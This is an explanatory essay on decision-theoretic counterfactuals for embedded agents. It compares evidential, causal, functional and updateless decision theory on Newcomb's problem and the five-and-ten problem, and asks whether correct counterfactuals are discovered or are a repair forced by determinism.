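# Decision-theoretic counterfactuals: discovered, or repaired after a change in our picture of the world?

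## Decision theories for agents that are part of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. In most versions of the theory, the agent lists its options, works out what would happen under each, and takes the one whose results are best on average. The second step relies on counterfactuals, which are statements or models of what would happen if something false were true. They seem unavoidable here, since the agent takes only one option but has to work out what would happen under the others too.

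Philosophers have disagreed about how to construct these imagined worlds since at least 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. There are now several theories, which recommend different acts in the same situation. There is also disagreement about what the theories are for. Perhaps they are attempts to find the correct way to construct the counterfactuals. Or perhaps our idea of choice developed alongside a picture of the world in which several futures were really open, that picture turned out to be wrong, and the theories are proposals for repairing the idea.

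A deterministic computer program illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a delivery firm runs a program that estimates the driving times on the north and south roads and prints the name of the faster one. The same code with the same inputs always prints the same word, and this morning it printed "north". The program also computed a time for the south road, which seems to describe what would have happened had it printed "south". But this code could not have printed "south" on this morning's inputs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask how to construct a world "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group concerned with future AI systems, and concluded that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals yet existed.

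The delivery firm can ignore all this because traffic on the south road does not depend on how the program works. It can imagine the van on that road without considering the code. This simplification fails when something relevant does depend on the program, such as the behavior of a second copy or of a rival who has read its source code. It can also fail when the program reasons about its own code, as in the five-and-ten problem, where it may take a $5 bill over a $10 one.

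People face a version of the puzzle too, if the laws of nature are deterministic. The laws and the initial state of the universe then determine what you do today. If you had done otherwise, it seems that either a law would have failed or the initial state would have been different. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that both consequences are counterintuitive, and that accepting either one is widely thought to cause problems for the most popular theory of rational choice.

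### Outside the game and inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain what is special about agents that are part of the world. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, try out every sequence of presses there, and pick the one that scores highest. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not part of the game.

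Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to improve, so her choice of act is itself a fact about that environment. Alexei can poke his universe and watch the result, but Emmy "is the universe poking itself" and has no controller, and no function to feed her options into.

Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which such an agent differs from Alexei. An embedded agent has no well-defined channels for input and output, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These features are related. For example, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and a copy blurs the boundary between what the agent does and what happens to it. Every human being is an embedded agent, and so is every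 program running on a real machine. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the standard theories of rational choice mostly describe Alexei.

### Four theories in one notation

The four theories that matter here all rank options by expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes in which likelier outcomes count for more. Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for the value the agent puts on that outcome. The expected utility of the act is then

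EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The theories agree about everything in this formula except the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, line the theories up in this way. On their account an agent starts from its model of the world and alters the model once for each act, to get a hypothetical world in which it performs that act. The theories prescribe different alterations. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who had already described decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". They also compare the hypothetical worlds to notes on scratch paper, tools that the agent makes out of its beliefs and then throws away. Even so, there could be a right and a wrong way of making the notes.

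**Evidential decision theory (EDT).** The agent chooses the option with the highest expected value conditional on its choosing that option. If *x* stands for what the agent has observed so far, and the upright bar for "given", then

P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | Act = *a*, *x*)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it does *a*, and asks what else it would then expect. This can differ from what would happen if it did *a*, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that you were going to take the $1, you would guess that you had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if you simply took the $1 instead of the $100, you would be poorer. EDT also has a technical problem, because calculating a probability conditional on an act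 means dividing by the probability of that act. An agent that has worked out that it will not do *a* gives *a* probability zero, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. EDT therefore cannot assign a value to the acts that a self-transparent deterministic agent leaves undone.

**Causal decision theory (CDT).** The agent chooses the option whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

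P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | do(Act = *a*), *x*)

The "do" stands for surgery on a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. We cut every arrow that leads into the act, set the act to *a*, and recalculate only the act's effects, so the past stays as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several older formulations, which give the same advice wherever their background assumptions hold. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent lists the ways in which the things it cares about might or might not depend causally on its acts, works out how good the act would be under each, and averages the results, weighted by probability.

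Cutting the arrows into an act is easy in a causal diagram, but an embedded agent's act has causes like any other event. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* says that CDT makes the decision look like magic, because no causal links lead into it at the moment of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein add that an accurate description of a machine includes transistors but no single item labelled "the act", so someone has to decide which parts count as the act before cutting the arrows.

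**Functional decision theory (FDT).** The agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the function it computes, wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. Call the function F. Then

P(*o* if *a*) = P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*))

An FDT agent uses Pearl's surgery, but performs it on a mathematical fact, the result of F for the input *x*, while a CDT agent performs it on a bodily movement. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither influences the other. Similarly, when an FDT agent imagines F giving a different output, it imagines every accurate prediction of F changing to match. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and treat causal dependence as a special case of it.

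The imagined world is logically impossible, because if F gives "north" for some input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. A counterfactual whose starting assumption is logically impossible is called a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of how to reason with these. FDT therefore takes as given a diagram of what depends on what, including logical dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that obtaining such a diagram from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can supply one.

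**Updateless decision theory (UDT).** The agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. A policy π is a complete rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent ranks whole policies,

EU(π) = Σ P(*o* | Policy = π) × U(*o*)

with P as it stood at the outset, and then performs whatever act the best policy assigns to *x*.

UDT began with Dai (2009), who in *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked readers to imagine being a program with access to its own source code. The universe is a larger program that calls this one as a subroutine, and the question is what follows from returning one output instead of another. Anything that calls the subroutine, or a logically equivalent one, receives the new output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the proposal out as a sum and identified the part that represents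 the counterfactual. This is a function M, the "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability that the world would run in a certain way if the program gave a certain output. Dai left open how M assigns these probabilities, and everything that is hard about counterfactuals lies in that step.

Dai's first version picked the best act for each observation separately. He later switched to choosing whole policies, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the reason with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, forgets doing so, learns that it is in the second round, and presses again. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent chooses each press separately and expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. If it compares complete policies, it sees that pressing green both times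 is best.

The same work contains a case in which the decision depends on whether the agent ignores an observation. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, provided that you would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent following CDT or EDT keeps its $10, because paying would now only lose money. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), while refusing had an expected value of zero.

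FDT and UDT are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, as UDT does, but use single acts in their exposition for simplicity. The remaining difference is mostly in the tools used. FDT, as they present it, operates on a diagram of dependencies, while UDT, in the form given above, conditions on a statement about the agent's own policy. Demski and colleagues regard this conditioning as closer in spirit to EDT.

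### Newcomb's problem

A puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick made famous remains the standard way of telling the theories apart. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted your choice and left. If she expected you to take B alone, she put the million in B. Otherwise, she left B empty.

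An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about the prediction. Given that it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and the agent therefore takes one box. This assumes that the agent was not certain beforehand of what it would do. If it was already sure it would two-box, it cannot condition on one-boxing, so it takes both.

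A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in B. If *p* is the probability that B is full, one-boxing has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The agent therefore takes both boxes. Usually the predictor has foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

An FDT agent imagines its decision function giving the output "one box", in which case the predictor, who modelled the function, has very probably filled B. If the agent imagines the output "two boxes", the predictor has very probably left B empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000. The calculation is the same for UDT, because the agent observes nothing before choosing that could make a policy differ from an act.

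| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| UDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |

Causal decision theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer but reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the set-up rewards irrationality. They say it may be wise, before the predictor arrives, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box afterwards. Defenders of FDT answer that the predictor rewards only what people do, regardless of how they decide to do it, and that they would take only one box even if both boxes were transparent.

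EDT and FDT calculate the same numbers here in different ways, but they disagree in a second case. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent that imagines abstaining has no reason to imagine that the lesion is absent too.

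Copies of a program are more common than predictors with a 99% record. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent holds the other's move fixed, finds that defecting always gets it 1 more, and defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1. A UDT agent compares only the two results that can occur, 2 and 1, and cooperates. Cooperation can still come out ahead when the copy is imperfect. If your opponent makes the same move as you 90% of the time, then by this reasoning cooperating has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

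### When the picture of the world changes

An ontology here is the set of kinds of things and relations that a theory or an agent uses to describe the world. A household's ontology includes chairs, coins and pets. An ontological shift happens when a new ontology replaces an old one and some of the old concepts have no exact counterpart in the new one.

*Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its goal refers to those objects. A prankster then replaces the model with modern particle physics. The coins are still in the house, but the program crashes because the new model contains only particles, which leaves the robot's goal with nothing to refer to.

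Dai took the idea from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which also tries out a remedy on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc had a computer search for the translation between the two models that best preserved their predictions about moves and sensations. The right-hand end of the new corridor matched the right-hand end of the old one, so the goal carried over unchanged. The new middle position had no single match, and the translation divided it about equally between the two old inner positions. Looking for a translation that preserves structure in this way does not guarantee that it will preserve everything.

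The question is whether choice has gone through a shift of this kind. In the ordinary concept of choice, several options are really open, and the past stays the same whichever one a person takes. This concept fits Alexei's situation perfectly. But if Emmy's world is deterministic, only one future fits both the past and the laws. A reader's comment under *Ontological Crisis in Humans* gives the dispute over free will as an example of such a shift. When told that they are physical systems, some people deny it, and others revise their notion of free will until it fits. Dai himself observes that people mostly do neither with their everyday concepts, and instead keep the old ontology and use physics when they need a better prediction.

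There are five main views of what decision theories do. On the discovery view, there is a correct way to construct counterfactuals for choice, regardless of which way we adopt, and the theories are attempts to find it. On the repair view, a decision theory is a proposed successor to a concept of choice that no longer fits the world. This resembles what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact and useful one. A third view is that the ordinary concept needs no repair, because determinism leaves intact everything in it that deliberation requires. A fourth, more radical view is that an agent can choose well without any counterfactuals. Finally, pluralists believe that more than one theory can be right, since the theories may be answers to different questions. For example, *Coherent Care* describes and opposes the position that UDT merely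 applies to policies the standard that EDT applies to acts.

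## The case that correct counterfactuals are discovered

If there is a correct way to construct counterfactuals, an agent can get them wrong. The best evidence for the discovery view comes from cases where an agent clearly does. In the simplest case, the five-and-ten problem, a program makes no logical errors and still chooses a $5 bill over a $10 bill.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant show that it is hard to write down a procedure that reliably does this if the agent knows its own code.

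Suppose first that the agent uses conditional probabilities and already knows that it will take the $5. The probability of getting $10, given that it takes the $10, is then 0/0. This is EDT's division by zero, and because of it the agent cannot find out that it is about to make a mistake.

An agent that uses logical proofs does no better. One program represents the universe and another represents the agent, and each can refer to the other's code.

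```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5

A():  spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof, though one would expect it never to find one.

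Two pieces of logic explain this. One is the meaning of "if". In standard logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is automatically true whenever P is false. The other is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "the system can prove P". Löb's theorem is

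□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P.

Now let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of S and that the agent has time to find it.
2. The agent then sees that 5 is more than 0 and takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
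4. A proof of S would therefore make S true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove as much.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent refuses the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. That conclusion is true only because the agent refuses, and thinking for longer does not help.

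They admit to cheating slightly, since this agent takes the $10 by default and only acts on proofs that favor the $5. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what the two acts pay, shortest first, and act on the first it found. In this universe it would take the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short. But we could replace the universe with a program that behaves identically and is harder to predict. The legitimate proof would then get longer while the spurious one hardly changed, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

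Other people could exploit this weakness. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any act, so an adversary can pick an act and show the agent the proof. The remedy is what researchers call the chicken rule. If the agent ever finds a proof that it will not take some act, it takes that act. A consistent system then cannot contain such a proof, so the agent never has to apply the rule.

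### Uncertainty and random exploration

A common reply is that no real machine can be certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail, so the probability of taking the $10 is slightly above zero and the division is defined. Demski and Garrabrant answer that this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can run into the same spurious proof within that 95%. A conditional probability can also be well defined without being sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do other harmful things too, so the agent expects going right to turn out badly and goes left, though there may be nothing wrong with the path on the right.

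Recent theory still relies on uncertainty of this kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define an agent that predicts its own acts along with everything else. It spreads its beliefs over "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. To keep the conditional probabilities defined, they assume that the agent gives every possible history nonzero probability, and they note that adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. This prevents division by zero. But if the random universe is the only one in which the agent takes the $10, then, conditional on taking it, the agent must conclude that it lives in that universe and will expect noise instead of $10.

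Experience does not correct the error either if the agent never tries the other act. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* examines agents that get their probabilities from a market of simulated traders who bet on mathematical statements. A trader can bet that an act would go badly if the agent took it. The agent then avoids the act, so nothing tests the bet. The trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

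Epsilon-exploration would force the agent to take each act with some small probability, and so to collect data on what follows. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about what happens when it acts normally. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule like the one the logical agents use: if the agent is too sure of what it will do, it does something else.

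Exploration works in many cases, but they also give one in which it misleads the agent. You are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. She wants someone who would not steal even with no chance of being caught. If you steal only in rare, random experiments, she may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off, so you conclude from your data that stealing is profitable. If you stole as a matter of policy, she would see that in your code and never hire you. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing for its usual reasons.

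### People take the $10

Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. When we describe the five-and-ten problem, we stand outside it. We have already divided the world into an agent and a universe with an agent-shaped hole, and we can try different agents in the hole, which an agent inside the problem cannot do. They concede that we may be fooling ourselves by setting up such problems this way.

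But they deny that calling counterfactuals "subjective, invented by the agent" would remove the puzzle. People easily take the $10, so they must be doing something that works, and nobody has managed to write it down. The worlds people imagine aren't especially sensible. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because she still concludes that the $5 is worse. A formal agent can make equally absurd predictions about taking the $10 and therefore never take it.

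This is a strong argument against the idea that any counterfactuals will do. The agent believes that taking the $10 would get it nothing, but anyone who reads the universe program can see that the program pays $10 to whoever takes the $10. The agent did not choose that fact and cannot change it by adopting another convention. The argument is weaker support for the claim that only one construction is correct, because people might get by with several rough methods that agree about bills on a table but disagree about predictors and copies.

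### Reasoning about the impossible

The five-and-ten agent made its mistake when reasoning from a supposition that contradicts its own code. A theory that repairs this mistake needs an account of counterpossibles. The exception is a theory that, like CDT, changes only the agent's bodily movement and lets the agent imagine an exact copy acting differently from itself.

Some counterpossibles seem easy to assess. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, mention whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, and the description would still seem right after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone gives no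 reason to prefer this description to any other.

Their first attempt uses diagrams much like FDT's, with a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the agent, both moves depend on this one node, so the agent cooperates.

They could not say how to draw such a diagram in general. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. The diagram would need a source of randomness if an opponent copied the agent 80% of the time and did the opposite the rest of the time. There is also no rule for how a change in the agent's output should affect other programs that behave like the agent without referring to it, or that act on an imperfect model of it.

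The second attempt uses proofs instead of diagrams. The environment is a program that contains the agent, so one can search for proofs of statements like "if the agent does *a*, the outcome is *o*". The algorithm starts with the best outcome, looks for any act that provably leads to it, and moves on to the next-best outcome if there is none. Against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either move earns 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and cooperates. The algorithm doesn't need to be told where the agent is in the environment, because it finds this through the proofs.

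This algorithm could not be run in practice, since it needs a device that can determine whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice. More seriously, the algorithm works only where there are proofs to find, which excludes environments with chance events, and it can misjudge other programs. Consider a program that always outputs Low, in an environment where High earns 3, Med earns 2 and Low earns 1. One can prove that this program never outputs Med. "If it outputs Med, it earns 3" is then automatically true, and if the algorithm checks Med before High, it selects Med as the best act.

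The algorithm avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If Peano arithmetic proved that the algorithm would not take some act, it would also prove that taking the act leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false supposition. The algorithm would then have to return that act, which would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent, or return another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the algorithm gets the best outcome anyway, or Peano arithmetic never proves that it won't take an act, and every implication it finds is genuine. In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm takes the $10. If it could prove that taking the $5 pays $10, it would take the $5 and receive $5, which contradicts the proof.

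Even so, Soares and Fallenstein, who were looking for a satisfactory general method, were not sure that one exists, or even that their questions about which laws of logic fail in the imagined world are meaningful.

A question on the forum LessWrong, *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, shows how much is still unspecified. If Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would presumably still be 4, but it is unclear whether there would be a particular counterexample, such as 14³ + 26³ = 29³, or just some counterexample. The same difficulty arises when an agent imagines defecting against a copy. It should presumably imagine that exact copies defect too, but perhaps also that all agents with a similar decision theory do, or even our distant ancestors, who might then have died out and left a world without humans. Most examples in this literature contain only exact copies and complete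 strangers.

### What later work has added

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a counterpossible, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent, can be false. On the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, all counterpossibles are true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) begins with two familiar examples. The first is that if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised. The second is that if he had done so, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. The first seems true and the second false, though squaring the circle is impossible.

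Huang and Wen's logic distinguishes kinds of impossibility. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can suppose that it has 50 and still reason normally, for example that it would still be a metal. They place such suppositions in worlds that obey classical logic, and outright contradictions in "anti-logical" worlds, where a statement and its negation can both be true. A conditional is true if its second part holds in all the worlds that the model selects for its first part, so a counterpossible can now be false. They prove that the logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules yield all and only the valid inferences.

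This is little help to an agent that wants to know what would happen if its program gave another output. If the agent keeps all of arithmetic fixed, the supposition is a contradiction and belongs in the anti-logical worlds, where the model assigns truth or falsity to each sentence arbitrarily. If the agent lets some of arithmetic change, someone has to decide which parts. The logic allows a distinction between the two sentences about Hobbes but doesn't provide one.

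Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that the lengths of proofs reveal which counterfactual consequences are real. If a supposition leads to one result by a short proof and to the opposite only by a long one, the first is what would happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which one act pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while the other act pays 5. In this example, the conjecture gives a consequence that intuitively is not real. The essay argues that we should trust this intuition even in such an unusual case. If that is right, people can recognize a wrong counterfactual before they have a theory of correct ones, much as they can recognize a faulty proof before they have a theory of proof.

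A related puzzle, *Troll Bridge*, shows that spurious reasoning does not always depend on a false supposition. A troll will blow up a bridge if an agent with inconsistent reasoning crosses it. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to disaster and crossed anyway, its reasoning would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So such a proof would make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to disaster, so it doesn't cross. The essay compares this with the smoking lesion. In both cases a hidden internal fault makes an act more likely and also causes the harm, and the agent avoids the act as if that would cure the fault.

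### Does the job pick out the conditional?

"If" can express many different relations, including those of standard logic, conditional probability and causal surgery, and any number that nobody has named. Someone who holds the discovery view needs a reason to think that one of them is correct for choice. The philosopher Andrew Bacon argues that a conditional's role in deliberation singles it out from the others.

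The examples above show how the role a conditional has to play can rule out some kinds of conditional. A conditional that guides choice has to distinguish between options the agent will not take. The "if" of standard logic cannot do this, because it makes every claim about what follows from an untaken act true. If the agent does not take the $10, it is true both that taking it brings nothing and that taking it brings a million dollars. Conditional probability fails when the agent is certain which act it will take. So a conditional can work well in logic or statistics and still be useless for choosing.

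Somebody has to say what the role is, but that choice doesn't settle what can fill it. If I ask for the shortest route to the station, I have decided what I want, but which route is shortest is still a matter of fact. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) provides an example from agent theory. It starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment but is not part of any of them, and studies a variant that predicts its own acts and its observations together. It is natural to require that such an agent learn very simple environments. The paper proves that when the environment merely repeats the agent's last act back to it, there are sequences of acts for which the variant never settles on this rule. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the variant learns any deterministic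 computable environment. Nobody could have decided these results by convention, although the proof of failure lets an adversary pick the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever pick them itself.

People who disagree about decision theory also disagree about the role a counterfactual should fill. A causal decision theorist wants a conditional that tracks what the act brings about. A defender of FDT wants one that also tracks what other copies of the algorithm do. Each can find a conditional that fits, and describing the role as "guiding rational choice" does not settle this, because they disagree about which choices are rational. Meulemans and colleagues say they prefer evidential conditionals to causal ones because evidential conditionals allow new kinds of cooperation between similar agents, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and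 do not easily allow causal surgery. They leave FDT aside, partly because it is hard to formalize in their setting. These are good reasons to use evidential conditionals, but they are not evidence that evidential conditionals are the correct ones.

### One correct construction, or several usable ones?

The $5 failure shows that some constructions are unusable. It doesn't show that only one is correct, because at least two avoid the failure. A CDT agent that represents its act separately from the rest of the world takes the $10, and so does Soares and Fallenstein's proof-search algorithm when it evaluates itself.

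In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong argues that the five-and-ten agent gets into difficulty because it knows too much about itself. He proposes another method, in which the agent forgets, or pretends to forget, everything except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p* and the $10 otherwise. Each value of *p* describes a consistent world, in which the agent expects 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) dollars. This is highest when *p* is zero, so the agent takes the $10 without supposing anything impossible or exploring at random. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten. The method depends on knowing which information to erase, and Leong leaves a general rule for that to future work.

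A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* goes further and calls the $5 failure a specific bug. The reader argues that researchers used the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" so that they could reuse existing proof systems, and that alternatives that avoid the problem should not be hard to invent. This diagnosis seems right about the original agent, but it does not explain why the troll also deters agents that use conditional probabilities.

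These methods agree on the five-and-ten problem but not on every other problem. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, for example, CDT defects and the proof-search algorithm cooperates. A defender of the discovery view can fairly reply that one observation never singles out a scientific theory either, and that further cases will rule out more theories. But the five-and-ten problem is such good evidence because everyone agrees on the answer. People disagree about the answers in the cases where the remaining theories differ, and only those cases could decide between the theories.

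Demski later tried to get further without relying on such verdicts. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise he can construct a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that the agent will accept but that together guarantee it a loss. He concludes that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals. But EDT agents behave foolishly at the troll's bridge. He suggests that one way to avoid this is to keep the two kinds of expectation equal in every real situation without calculating one from the other, so that they can differ in some hypothetical situations. This condition does not determine what the agent should expect in the hypothetical situations where they differ, so an agent could satisfy it in more than one way.

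## The case that determinism forces a repair

If several constructions avoid the five-and-ten problem, perhaps there was never just one to find. In August 2022, Chris Leong, who proposed that an agent should forget what it knows about its own choice, suggested that the search has been so hard because we are trying to carry a concept from one picture of the world into another that has no place for it. On his view, we should not expect one neat way of doing this. This would also explain why the rival theories differ in kind, with some based on a change in a bodily movement and others on a change in a function or a policy. That December, he set out the argument in steps and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

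### Three beliefs that conflict

Leong starts from what he calls our naive ontology, the picture of the world that people use when they are not doing philosophy or science. It contains two beliefs about choice:

- Nothing settles our choices before we make them.
- The past and the present state of the universe are the same whichever choice we make.

Science, he thinks, has added another:

- Each state of the brain at the moment of decision allows only one choice.

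Suppose you are deciding between tea and coffee, and both are open to you. Since a brain state allows only one choice, choosing tea would require a different brain state from choosing coffee. But your brain is part of the present universe, which is supposed to be the same whatever you choose. So the three beliefs can't all be true.

Leong gives up the belief that nothing settles our choices in advance. He knows this is contentious and does not argue for it at length. Compatibilists would deny that the ordinary concept conflicts with determinism. Leong sets quantum chance aside because it allows randomness but not free will.

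This leaves a deterministic agent with only one option it could ever have taken, which is trivially the best. To get a real comparison, we have to add an imagined world for each further option, and it isn't obvious what sort of thing these worlds should be. The old conflict also reappears inside them. Suppose you had tea and imagine having coffee instead. If your brain is in the same state as before, it could not have produced that choice. If it is in a different state, the past must have been different too. Giving up open choices makes our beliefs about the actual world consistent, but we still need a way to imagine the other worlds.

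### The same conflict in academic philosophy

Philosophers had already found this conflict in another way. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) uses the example of blinking once more than you did while reading a sentence. If determinism is true, and the distant past and the laws of nature would both have been the same had you blinked the extra time, it follows that if you had blinked the extra time, you would not have.

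Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ, though only slightly. In our best deterministic theories, a small enough change at the beginning stays small for as long as we like. So some possible history obeys the laws, stays extremely close to the actual one until just before you blink, and then diverges. Almost everything we ordinarily say about the past would still be true in that history. David Lewis instead kept the past exactly as it was and allowed a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws shortly before the act.

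Dorr objects that Lewis's view would distort our practical lives. He imagines Frank, whose career would have been a mistake if a certain deterministic law were false. If the past had to stay the same, Frank could have acted differently only if the law had been false. So whenever he did something foolish, he could console himself that if he had acted differently, he would have wasted his career. Nancy also believes the law, but her career was a mistake if it is true. Her best option is always the one she is least confident she will take, so she can never settle on anything.

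Holding the past fixed can also cost money, as a bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates. Suzie believes that she is free to take either of two bets, and also that earlier events have already determined which one she takes. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. The payoffs are as follows:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
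| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because Suzie can't change what happened yesterday, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if her beliefs are right, taking Bet 1 means that P is false and she loses $1, while taking Bet 2 means that P is true and she wins $1. The outcomes in which she wins or loses $10 then can't happen.

If a decision theory values an option by its average payoff on the supposition that the agent takes it, redefining "if" cannot let the agent hold both the past and the laws fixed. Elga (2021) proves this in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. The result covers EDT and the usual versions of CDT.

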